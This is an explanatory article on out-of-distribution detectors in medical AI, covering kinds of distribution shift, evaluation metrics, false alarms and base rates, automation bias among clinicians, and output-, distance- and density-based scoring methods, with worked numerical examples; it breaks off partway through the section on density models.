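# Out-of-distribution detectors in medicine: certification, clinical validation and the safety case

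## What an out-of-distribution detector does in a clinical system

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is software that checks whether an input to a medical AI model resembles the data that developers built and validated the model for. The input may be a retinal photograph, a CT scan or a row of laboratory results. If the input does not resemble that data, the system withholds the model's output and passes the case to a clinician, which is called deferral.

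The check matters because an ordinary classifier always returns an answer from a fixed list, whatever the input. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, trained a standard model on retinal photographs in nine categories, one of them "normal". They point out that such a model will assign one of the nine categories to a disease outside its list, and even to a picture that does not show a retina. That answer looks like any other. If it is wrong and nothing in the system signals the error, the result is a silent failure.

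### From the camera to the clinician

In a clinic that screens people with diabetes for eye disease, a technician photographs the fundus, the back of the eye. The file goes to the hospital's image archive, and routing software forwards it to the screening model. The same archive holds chest X-rays and may hold images from a slit lamp, a microscope used mostly for the front of the eye, so one mislabelled file can send the model the wrong image. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, lists slit-lamp views and chest X-rays among the images that can enter a fundus workflow by mistake, where a conventional system may still report a probability of disease.

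The detector first gives each image a score, s(x), that rises as the image looks less like the model's training data. Detectors can compute this score from the model's outputs, from its internal features or with a separate network. The system then compares the score with a fixed threshold, τ. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, write the rule as G(x) = 1 if s(x) > τ and G(x) = 0 otherwise, where 1 means "flag".

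Designers usually choose τ by looking at scores on familiar data. *RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye-screening pathway that first measures nine photographic properties, such as sharpness, contrast and colour saturation. It refers any image more unusual than 99% of the validation photographs before a diagnostic model runs, so about one ordinary photograph in a hundred goes to a human by design. Wang and colleagues' model instead produces a diagnosis and an uncertainty score together, and a score above the threshold sends the case to an ophthalmologist for a second look.

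A chest X-ray is easy to tell from a fundus image. The VUNO filter computes 39 simple properties of an image, of which the most important were a round outline, dark corners and smooth texture. On external data, it separated fundus from non-fundus images with 99.9% accuracy, in 31 milliseconds. It is less certain that the filter would reject a slit-lamp photograph, because it learned from labelled examples of non-fundus images, and neither its training nor its test data included a slit-lamp set.

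The next step after a deferral depends on why the case was deferred. If an X-ray was submitted by mistake, someone has to find the right file, but if the image shows a retinal disease that the model has no category for, the patient needs a diagnosis.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An in-distribution input resembles the data on which the model was trained and validated. In this case, that means a clear fundus photograph of an adult with diabetes, taken with a camera that the developers used. An OOD input differs from that data in its content, the patient group or how it was acquired. Hong and colleagues give the example of a child's chest X-ray sent to a model built on data from adults.

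Near-OOD inputs resemble valid ones, as when a good fundus photograph shows a disease absent from training. Far-OOD inputs clearly differ from valid ones, as when a chest X-ray is submitted in place of a fundus photograph. Near-OOD inputs were harder for the detector of Wang and colleagues to catch. It flagged 87% and 82% of images in two collections of retinal diseases absent from training, compared with 96% to more than 99% in three collections of pictures that were not fundus photographs.

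Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the diagnostic task stays the same. The standard example is a new fundus camera. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical benchmarks, creates covariate shift in brain scans by withholding every image from one type of MRI scanner. The task is still to tell Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition. *OpenMIBOOD* uses scans of brains with stroke lesions as near-OOD data, and scans of the heart and abdomen as far-OOD data.

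The borders between kinds of shift are partly a matter of choice. Gutbrod and colleagues classed CT scans of the same patients as near-OOD, although the diagnoses still applied, because a model built on MRI could not be expected to work on them. Hong and colleagues would class any change of imaging method as a "contextual" shift and reject the images outright. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the wider field, most researchers use "OOD" only for unseen classes, while some include covariate shift. So a detector with excellent published results on unseen diseases may never have been tested on images from a new camera. Whether it should flag those images is a clinical decision. A flag is a nuisance if the developers have shown that the model works on them.

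### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong outputs and drifting populations

The score in this pathway measures how unusual an input is. People often mistake it for a measure of whether the model's output is wrong or whether the patients or equipment have changed as a whole.

To address the first confusion, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. A perfect OOD detector, which flags every OOD input and nothing else, would still reject unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly and accept familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. They also brightened ordinary test photographs in steps. The classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and then 38%, but no step marked the point where the photographs became OOD.

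They advise judging a monitor by the errors it catches. That seems right for a safety test, and the retinal evidence supports it. Sulman and colleagues counted a decision as unsafe if the model got the normal-or-abnormal call wrong or missed any disease present. By that strict definition, 229 of 640 decisions (36%) were unsafe on test photographs from the same collection as the training data. An OOD detector has no reason to flag most of those images, so Sulman and colleagues also use a failure predictor, which estimates the chance that a given decision is unsafe. Predicting failures is hard too. With a weaker diagnostic model, referring the riskiest fifth of cases caught 119 of 280 unsafe decisions.

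The two questions have the same answer for some inputs. No diabetic retinopathy grade is correct for a chest X-ray, so any grade the model gives is a model failure (a clinically unacceptable output).

Population drift can happen without any single image being unusual. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) trained a diabetic retinopathy classifier on a large, ethnically mixed collection. It caught 66% of the cases that needed referral. Across ethnic groups the figure ranged from 50% to 79%, though the lowest value comes from a group that supplied only about 1% of the test images. If a hospital used this model mainly for patients from a group on which it does badly, it would miss a larger share of disease than it did in validation. A detector that scores one image at a time would not flag the change, because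 every photograph would still resemble some of the training photographs.

Finding such a shift requires comparing groups of images. In the method that worked best for Koch and colleagues, a second classifier learns to tell a batch of old images from a batch of new ones. If it succeeds on images held back from its training, the batches differ. The method detected changes in image quality after training on 500 examples. Detecting a change in the proportion of men and women took 30,000 examples, and even then the test succeeded only 79% of the time. People cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph.

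Some drift cannot be detected from the inputs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift from concept drift, in which the relation between the inputs and the correct label changes but the distribution of the inputs does not. If a screening programme lowered its threshold for referral, for example, the photographs would look the same as before, but the model's answers would be out of date. Checking the answers directly would reveal this, but *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift in deployed machine learning* explains that hospitals rarely can, because confirming the true diagnosis may mean following patients for years.

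A monitoring service may therefore need several kinds of check. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated such a service with past chest X-rays at two National Health Service trusts in Britain. It looked for individual outlier images, gradual changes in how often the AI reported each finding, and changes in how often human readers accepted its output. The outliers, which the study reports for one trust only, were mostly images with correctable quality problems. At one trust, the readers agreed with the AI more and more as the weeks passed, a change that no OOD score would show and that may mean they had begun to check its output less.

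### Measuring a detector on ten images

Suppose a detector gives ten images the following invented scores, where higher means more unusual.

| Image | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Five clear fundus photographs | In-distribution | 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 |
| Slightly blurred but usable fundus photograph | In-distribution | 60 |
| Fundus photograph of a disease absent from training | Near-OOD | 25 |
| Fundus photograph of another such disease | Near-OOD | 50 |
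| Slit-lamp photograph | Far-OOD | 80 |
| Chest X-ray | Far-OOD | 95 |

With the threshold at 45, the detector flags three of the four OOD images and one of the six acceptable inputs, the blurred photograph. Detector sensitivity is the share of inputs it should flag that it does flag, which is 75% here. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable inputs it flags, 17%, and specificity is one minus that, 83%.

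Both figures change with the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. It is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random in-distribution image. Four OOD images and six in-distribution images make 24 pairs. The OOD image with a score of 25 ranks above four in-distribution images, the one with a score of 50 ranks above five, and the other two rank above all six. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

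FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. With six in-distribution images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be just above 60. The detector then accepts two of the four OOD images, the two showing unseen diseases, so its FPR95 is 50% despite a respectable AUROC.

"False positive" can mean either of two errors, depending on which class a paper treats as positive. Many papers choose in-distribution inputs, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. FPR95 comes from this convention. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) instead treats OOD inputs as positive (label 1), so a false positive is a usable photograph sent to a doctor unnecessarily. At the threshold of 45, the toy detector's false positive rate is 25% under the first convention and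 17% under the second. Some papers mix the two conventions, as Gutbrod and colleagues do when they declare OOD the positive class but define FPR95 by the share of in-distribution data accepted. Anyone comparing papers should therefore check which error each rate counts.

### Why the model's own confidence is a poor warning

Since a classifier already reports a probability with each answer, the cheapest detector would flag the answers with low probability. Its weakness begins with the arithmetic. A classifier computes a raw score z for each category, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

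p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax probabilities add up to one across the known categories, leaving nothing for "none of these". They depend only on the differences between the raw scores. If a classifier with nine retinal categories is given a chest X-ray and assigns one category a raw score of 5 and the other eight a score of 0, softmax gives the first a probability of 95%.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem comes from what the network learns, more than from the scoring formula. Training a network only to separate cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes both from aeroplanes, so it may confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the two share some feature. Its confidence applies only to the choice among known labels. For 14 image classifiers, confidence-type scores had an average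 FPR95 above 60%.

A model can also be uncertain about familiar images, because they can be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues built one test set from early or unclear cases of diseases their model had been trained on, and its uncertainty score (a more elaborate measure than softmax confidence) flagged 48% of them. The flags were useful for catching likely errors, since the model did much better on the remaining images, but they did not show that a disease was new to the model.

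Gutbrod and colleagues found that a surgical classifier could be more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. The classifier recognised instruments in videos of human gallbladder operations. Its "grasper" predictions had an average confidence of 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from robotic kidney surgery in pigs, which used different instruments. For those frames, detectors based on the classifier's outputs had an average AUROC of 0.34, so flagging the least confident predictions would have done worse than flagging at random.

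The reliability of a model's confidence varies even on the kind of image the model was built for. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of estimating uncertainty on 242,000 fundus photographs but did not test OOD detection. With one network design, the average gap between confidence and observed accuracy was under 5 percentage points for diabetic retinopathy and about 26 for age-related macular degeneration. Methods that required more computation did not reliably identify errors better than simple confidence did.

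Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that these networks can become almost certain of their predictions far from the data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in one region, where the raw scores take the form αVx + a, with V and a fixed. The gaps between the scores then grow in proportion to α. In a two-category model whose gap is α/10, confidence is 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100. Under a mild condition on V, confidence approaches 100% for almost every starting direction.

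Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit and α cannot grow forever. The evidence that a chest X-ray will get a confident answer is therefore experimental. A patient record comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, since a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit can be a thousand times too large. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a category that comes to dominate the original ones as an input moves away from the training data. This helps with extreme values, but the proof does not cover the network's confidence on a sharp fundus photograph of an unlisted disease, because such an image is not far from the training data in this sense.

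## Why missed and false alarms cost more in medicine

On a benchmark, each missed or false alarm lowers a detector's score slightly. In a hospital, a missed alarm can let a wrong output go unnoticed. A false alarm makes a patient wait and adds to what staff must check, and if false alarms are frequent, staff may stop checking them.

### After a missed alarm

Suppose an eye-screening model grades a photograph as "no retinopathy" when it shows a disease outside the model's categories, and the detector doesn't flag it. If the grade is final, the patient goes home untreated. If a clinician signs off each result, the clinician may notice the error. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, gives some idea of how often clinicians catch such errors.

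*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, after seeing a category they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The AI was simulated, and 12 errors in 40 would be a lot for a product in clinical use, so the drop may not be the same size in a hospital.

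*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a real model and found a smaller effect. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold used in DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 assisted readings (7%), an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone was right with the AI's help, and on average the AI brought estimates closer to the truth. The 7% understates the risk when the AI is wrong, because the denominator includes readings on which the AI was correct. However, nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation between two estimates.

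Physicians trained to use AI still seem to be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the physicians who received error-free suggestions.

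Evidence from settings closer to practice is more mixed. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. They listed the right diagnosis in 75% of consultations with AI assistance and 62% without it. When the AI was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its error in 56% of consultations where its suggestion was shown and 39% where it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real care, in which a classifier could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison did not isolate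 cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

The trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is perhaps the closest thing to a test of flagging. It had 72 physicians and six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but how much of the gain came from the traffic light alone is unknown. A general warning may be less effective. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

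### False alarms and the base rate

Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 scans through a model that fails on 3% of them. The detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for these failures, so its false alarm rate is 10%. The table compares the hospital's scans with a test set of the same size in which the model fails on half the scans.

| | Hospital, 3% failures | Test set, 50% failures |
|---|---|---|
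| Failures caught | 270 | 4,500 |
| Failures missed | 30 | 500 |
| False alarms | 970 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 22% | 90% |

The hospital's staff receive 1,240 flags, and almost four in five are false. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × failure rate) / (sensitivity × failure rate + false alarm rate × (1 − failure rate))

Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both columns, so a paper that reports only these, or only an AUROC, does not show the difference.

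In clinical practice, software that looks for disease also raises many false alarms when the disease is rare. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) evaluated an AI that looks for bleeding in the head, using 61,704 CT scans. The AI had a sensitivity of 75.6% and a specificity of 92.1%, but only 21.1% of its flags were correct because just 2.7% of the scans showed a bleed. A more accurate tool can have the same problem if the disease is rarer. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a guide for radiologists, describes an AI that searched the routine scans of over 3,000 cancer patients for unexpected lung clots. Its sensitivity and specificity were both above 97%, but 68 of its 104 alerts were false because only 1.3% of the patients had a clot. Bleeds are more common in unselected emergency patients, and *Diagnostic performance and clinical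 applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* puts the share of correct bleed alerts in this group at 50% to 61%.

In the invented hospital, the detector raises 3.6 false alarms for each failure it catches. That is a good trade-off if a false alarm means a second look at an image and a failure means an untreated haemorrhage, but a worse one if each false alarm brings a healthy person back to the clinic for new photographs.

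Even a second look takes time. In the head CT evaluation, radiologists took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read a falsely flagged scan and 8 minutes 38 seconds to read an unflagged scan with no bleed. Across the 4,464 false flags in 14 months, the difference adds up to about 77 hours. The flags may not have caused all of it, since scans that the software misclassifies may also be harder for radiologists to read.

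A deferral can delay a patient's diagnosis by more than a minute if the model is used to find urgent cases. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a hospital deployment in which AI cut the median time to detect a brain bleed from 512 minutes to 19. If the deferral sends the scan back to the ordinary queue, a patient with a bleed may lose most of that gain.

### How staff learn to ignore flags

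Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists in a national practice who had access to a bleed detector. Only 12 thought its false alarms were acceptably rare, and 22 said the time spent on them outweighed the benefits. Although the earlier evaluation had found that the AI caught three-quarters of bleeds, 21 radiologists agreed that it correctly identified most of them. Del Gaizo and colleagues link this to the "accuracy paradox", in which a tool with good accuracy figures seems inaccurate to its users because most of its alerts are false. Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, in *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting*, used the same paradox to explain why radiologists disliked a stroke algorithm.

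Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms from patient monitors at three Swedish emergency departments in two months. Most reported a technical fault such as a loose sensor. A nurse told the researchers that the alarms lead to "the boy who cried wolf". Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms, and one second longer for every 128 extra alarms per hour. They took a median of 132 seconds to confirm less severe clinical alarms, and fewer than five extra alarms per hour were enough to add a second. Busy hours bring more alarms and leave less time to answer them, so the alarms themselves may not have caused the delay. Still, staff seem to have kept responding quickly to the alarms they took most seriously, which is an argument for ranking a detector's flags by urgency.

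*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that prescribers override a median of 87% of drug-interaction warnings. Many of those overrides are probably right. The same review describes a hospital that generated 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant, before it redesigned the system. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians dismiss true alerts too. If staff overrode 87% of the 1,240 flags in the invented hospital at random, they would act on about 35 of the 270 failures that the detector caught, and its sensitivity in practice would fall from 90% to 12%. Real clinicians would choose better than at random, but how much better depends on whether a flag gives them information to judge it by.

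The effects of alerts vary. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found 30 studies in which alerts had mostly negative effects, 14 with positive effects and 4 with mixed effects. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described fatigue with certain types of alert or under time pressure, but none felt it all the time.

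A clinician can easily ignore a warning shown next to a diagnosis. If the system truly defers, it shows no diagnosis, so a tired clinician cannot just accept one. But false alarms still create work, and a department frustrated by that work can raise the threshold or switch the detector off.

### Patients the model does not know

Patients tend to be unfamiliar to a model when hospitals rarely see them or researchers leave them out. People with rare diseases are unfamiliar almost by definition, and so are children if developers built the model using data from adults. Researchers also exclude some patients to keep the images comparable. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) excluded women with breast implants or a history of breast surgery, so its results cannot show how well the AI would read those women's mammograms.

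In *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) pointed to skin-lesion classifiers that matched dermatologists overall but did worse on darker skin, because the training images came mostly from fair-skinned patients. They also called for methods to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. In *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) found that models used in intensive care and in predicting falls both made worse predictions for OOD patients.

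Deferring a case can protect patients from groups that are scarce in the training data, because a clinician's judgement replaces a prediction that nobody has validated for them. It can also make them wait longer than other patients. Whether it helps depends largely on who picks up the case and how soon. In a hypothetical clinic, 10% of patients belong to such a group, and the detector flags 28% of acceptable images from that group and 8% of those from everyone else. The overall false alarm rate is only 10%, but patients in the smaller group are three and a half times as likely as the others to face a needless delay.

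A detector can also flag such a group too rarely. Azizmalayeri found that current methods catch obvious shifts in patient records but perform poorly on subtle ones. If a detector missed patients in the ethnic groups for which Koch and colleagues' retinal classifier did worse, those patients would get less reliable predictions without a warning. A hospital therefore needs to know, for each group it serves, how often the detector misses patients it should flag and how often it raises false alarms.

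### The argument for a guarantee

The inputs most likely to defeat a detector are rare and varied, so a test on a sample of patients measures these failures less well than it measures common, similar errors. Suppose one scan in 10,000 shows a particular combination, such as an uncommon implant imaged on an old scanner. A study of 10,000 scans then has a 37% chance of containing no such case. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of these scans, researchers would need to test it on about 300 of them without a miss, which means collecting about three million scans at the natural rate. There are many such combinations, and nobody has a complete list.

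An average can hide a failure even when the sample contains the affected cases. In the 10,000-scan example, suppose ten of the 300 failures occur in children with one kind of implant and the detector misses all ten. If it catches 270 of the other 290, its overall sensitivity is still 90%. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* cites a milder example, an evaluation in which a commercial stroke system found more than 87% of blockages in the first segment of a major brain artery but only 69% of those in the next segment, where patients may still benefit from a procedure to remove the clot. Kelly and colleagues give an example involving hospitals, in which a chest X-ray model with one fixed threshold had a specificity of 57% on one dataset and 100% on another.

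A model also misses the same kinds of cases at every hospital that installs it, whereas two radiologists seldom overlook exactly the same things.

Together, these points make a strong case for asking for a proof, which can hold for every input in a defined set, including those no study sampled. But the set is hard to define. "Every scan of a disease absent from training" has no mathematical boundary, and current certificates cover only inputs within a stated distance of a given input. A guarantee against missed alarms is also useful only with a limit on false alarms, because a detector could meet it by flagging every scan.

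### When a clinician reviews every case

One may object that this overstates the danger, because the AI does not treat patients. Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026) write in *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* that a physician made the final decision in all reported deployments in medical imaging. If a competent doctor examines each case anyway, a missed alarm should do little harm, and ordinary testing may be enough.

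The objection is sound when the review is independent. For that, the clinician must reach a judgement before seeing the model's output, with enough time, and have some way to resolve a disagreement. The bleed-detection survey is mildly encouraging about clinicians' willingness to disagree with the AI. Only 2 of the 65 radiologists trusted it when it conflicted with their own impression. Four said they looked less carefully at scans it had marked negative, though people may not report their own carelessness accurately.

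In a study by Sossavi and colleagues, four radiologists acted as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women, with the first reader's marks on the screen. The odds that they overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from an AI as when it came from a colleague, mainly because they removed the AI's false marks. They were worse at finding cancers that had not been marked. In 52 readings the first reader, human or AI, had missed a cancer, and the second reader found it in only 20 of them.

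An unlisted disease may be even harder to notice, because nobody is looking for it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. 83% of them missed a picture of a gorilla that had been inserted into the scans, though it was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Some outputs are also hard to check. A radiologist can look at the place where software has marked a bleed, but a risk score computed from hundreds of laboratory values has no single place to look. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

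Time pressure weakens review further. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown for half the images. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 readings with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But in those readings, the experts' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. The numbers are small, and Rosbach and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive only. Across all readings, the experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure.

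A good detector might make reviewers less careful. In the 10,000-scan example, 30 failures remain among 8,760 unflagged outputs, about one in 290. A clinician who has seen the AI get hundreds of cases right in a row has some reason to relax. No trial described here tested whether detectors have this effect, but Dratsch and colleagues used a run of only ten correct suggestions to build trust.

Review can also come too late. If triage software wrongly gives a scan low priority, a radiologist may not read it until hours after treatment should have begun.

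The saving that attracts hospitals to AI often comes from skipping the review, since reading every scan independently takes about as long as reading it without AI. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* examines systems that separate normal from abnormal X-rays without directly involving a radiologist. These systems are appealing because radiologists are scarce and most screening X-rays are normal. The objection no longer applies to the scans that such a system clears, because no radiologist reviews them. If the model in the 10,000-scan example worked this way, any of the 30 missed failures that it had called normal would be issued as final results.

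## How detectors score scans and patient records

When nobody reviews the results that a system clears, a patient's protection depends on one number, the detector's score s(x). Detectors compute this score from the network's output, distances between its internal features, a statistical model of ordinary images, or the disagreement among several networks. Each approach has a typical way of failing, and medical data make some of those failures more likely.

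### Scores from the model's output

The simplest score uses the softmax probabilities p(k) that a classifier computes anyway. It takes the largest one, the maximum softmax probability, and subtracts it from one so that the score rises as confidence falls:

s(x) = 1 − max_k p(k)

This score fails whenever the classifier is confident about an unfamiliar image. The energy score uses the raw scores z instead:

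s(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T, the temperature, is a constant, often set to 1. The energy score reflects the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. Suppose a two-category classifier produces raw scores of 12 and 10 for a familiar image and 2 and 0 for an unfamiliar one. Softmax gives the leading category 88% both times. The energy scores are −12.1 and −2.1, so the second image ranks as more unusual. This advantage disappears if an unfamiliar image also produces large raw scores.

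A segmentation model, which outlines an organ or tumour, produces a probability for every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), so the detector has to combine millions of values. In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) averaged these values over the whole scan. They worked with models that outline the liver, and for most of these models they counted a scan as OOD if the outline's Dice coefficient (its overlap with a reference outline, where 100% is a perfect match) was below 95%. Their results therefore measure how well the detectors identified model failures, whatever the cause.

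A hospital could not have predicted from the formulas for softmax confidence and energy how well they would perform in either of two tests. On 27 MRI scans from one cancer centre, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 and energy had 0.55. For a related model tested on 352 scans from another hospital, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.57 and energy had 0.61.

### Distances in feature space

A network turns an image into a long list of numbers, its features, before it computes an answer. Distance-based detectors compare the features of a new image, f, with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance D uses the training mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

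D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

For a classifier, developers often calculate a separate mean for each category, use one covariance matrix Σ for all of them, and keep the distance to the nearest mean. *DBMF* (Yue, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) does this for endoscopy images.

An invented example with two features, sharpness and contrast, shows what Σ does. Both have a mean of 50 and a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2) in the training photographs. Sharp photographs tend to have high contrast, so the covariance between the two is 3. Then

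Σ = [4 3; 3 4] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/7) × [4 −3; −3 4]

If a photograph's sharpness differs from the mean by a and its contrast by b, the formula becomes

D² = (4a² − 6ab + 4b²) / 7

If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 5% of ordinary photographs have a D² above 5.99, which can serve as the threshold.

| Photograph | Sharpness | Contrast | Straight-line distance from mean | D² | Result |
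|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 52 | 2.8 | 1.1 | Accepted |
| B | 52 | 48 | 2.8 | 8.0 | Flagged |
| C | 54 | 54 | 5.7 | 4.6 | Accepted |

Each of B's values is only one standard deviation from the mean, but the combination is rare because a sharp photograph seldom has low contrast. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this, so the detector flags B. Photograph C lies twice as far from the mean as B but passes, because the training photographs vary widely in that direction and the formula gives less weight to differences along it.

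That discount can make a detector miss things that a person would notice at once. Anthony, Liang and colleagues trained skin-lesion classifiers on photographs without ink marks and tested detectors on photographs with them (*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, 2026). The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. Black ink looks less like the training data, so one would expect it to be easier to detect.

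Most of the 40 methods tested were worse at detecting marks or colour charts that did not resemble the lesion. The AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for feature-based methods and 1.5 for confidence-based ones. Recolouring the charts in the same photographs gave similar results, so other differences between the images were not the cause. In a further test on chest X-rays, darkening the heart in every training image made the detector better at finding dark squares than bright ones.

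Their explanation is that colour changes lie largely along directions in which the training features already vary widely, as in photograph C. The correlation was moderate (0.47), but removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap. The misses matter clinically because the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and by 9 on those with black ink.

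A nearest-neighbour detector does without a mean and covariance. It finds the k-th closest training image, z_k, and uses the distance to it:

s(x) = ‖f(x) − f(z_k)‖

This method suits training data that form several clusters, such as scans from different hospitals, which a single Gaussian describes poorly. However, straight-line distance gives every feature equal weight, so many irrelevant features can outweigh a few useful ones.

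Each hospital that uses the detector also needs the features of every training image, and privacy rules or commercial contracts may forbid sharing them. Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *DIsoN*, propose leaving the data with the developer. For each new scan, the hospital and the developer jointly train a network to tell that scan from the training set, exchanging only the network's parameters. Unusual scans take fewer rounds of training to separate, so the number of rounds indicates how unusual a scan is. The method compared well with existing detectors on 12 tasks in four kinds of medical image, but it requires a new training run for every patient and a working connection to the developer.

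The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of score. Yue and colleagues treated normal parts of the digestive tract as in-distribution and images of disease or polyp removal as OOD. On one dataset, with the network ResNet18, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.84. With DeiT, the figures were 0.87 and 0.95.

### Densities and reconstructions

A density model estimates how probable an image is among ordinary ones, and the detector uses s(x) = −log p(x). One kind, a normalising flow, is a reversible network g that turns an image into values with a known simple distribution, p_Z. The density of the image is then

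log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of g, and its determinant corrects for the way g stretches or compresses space.

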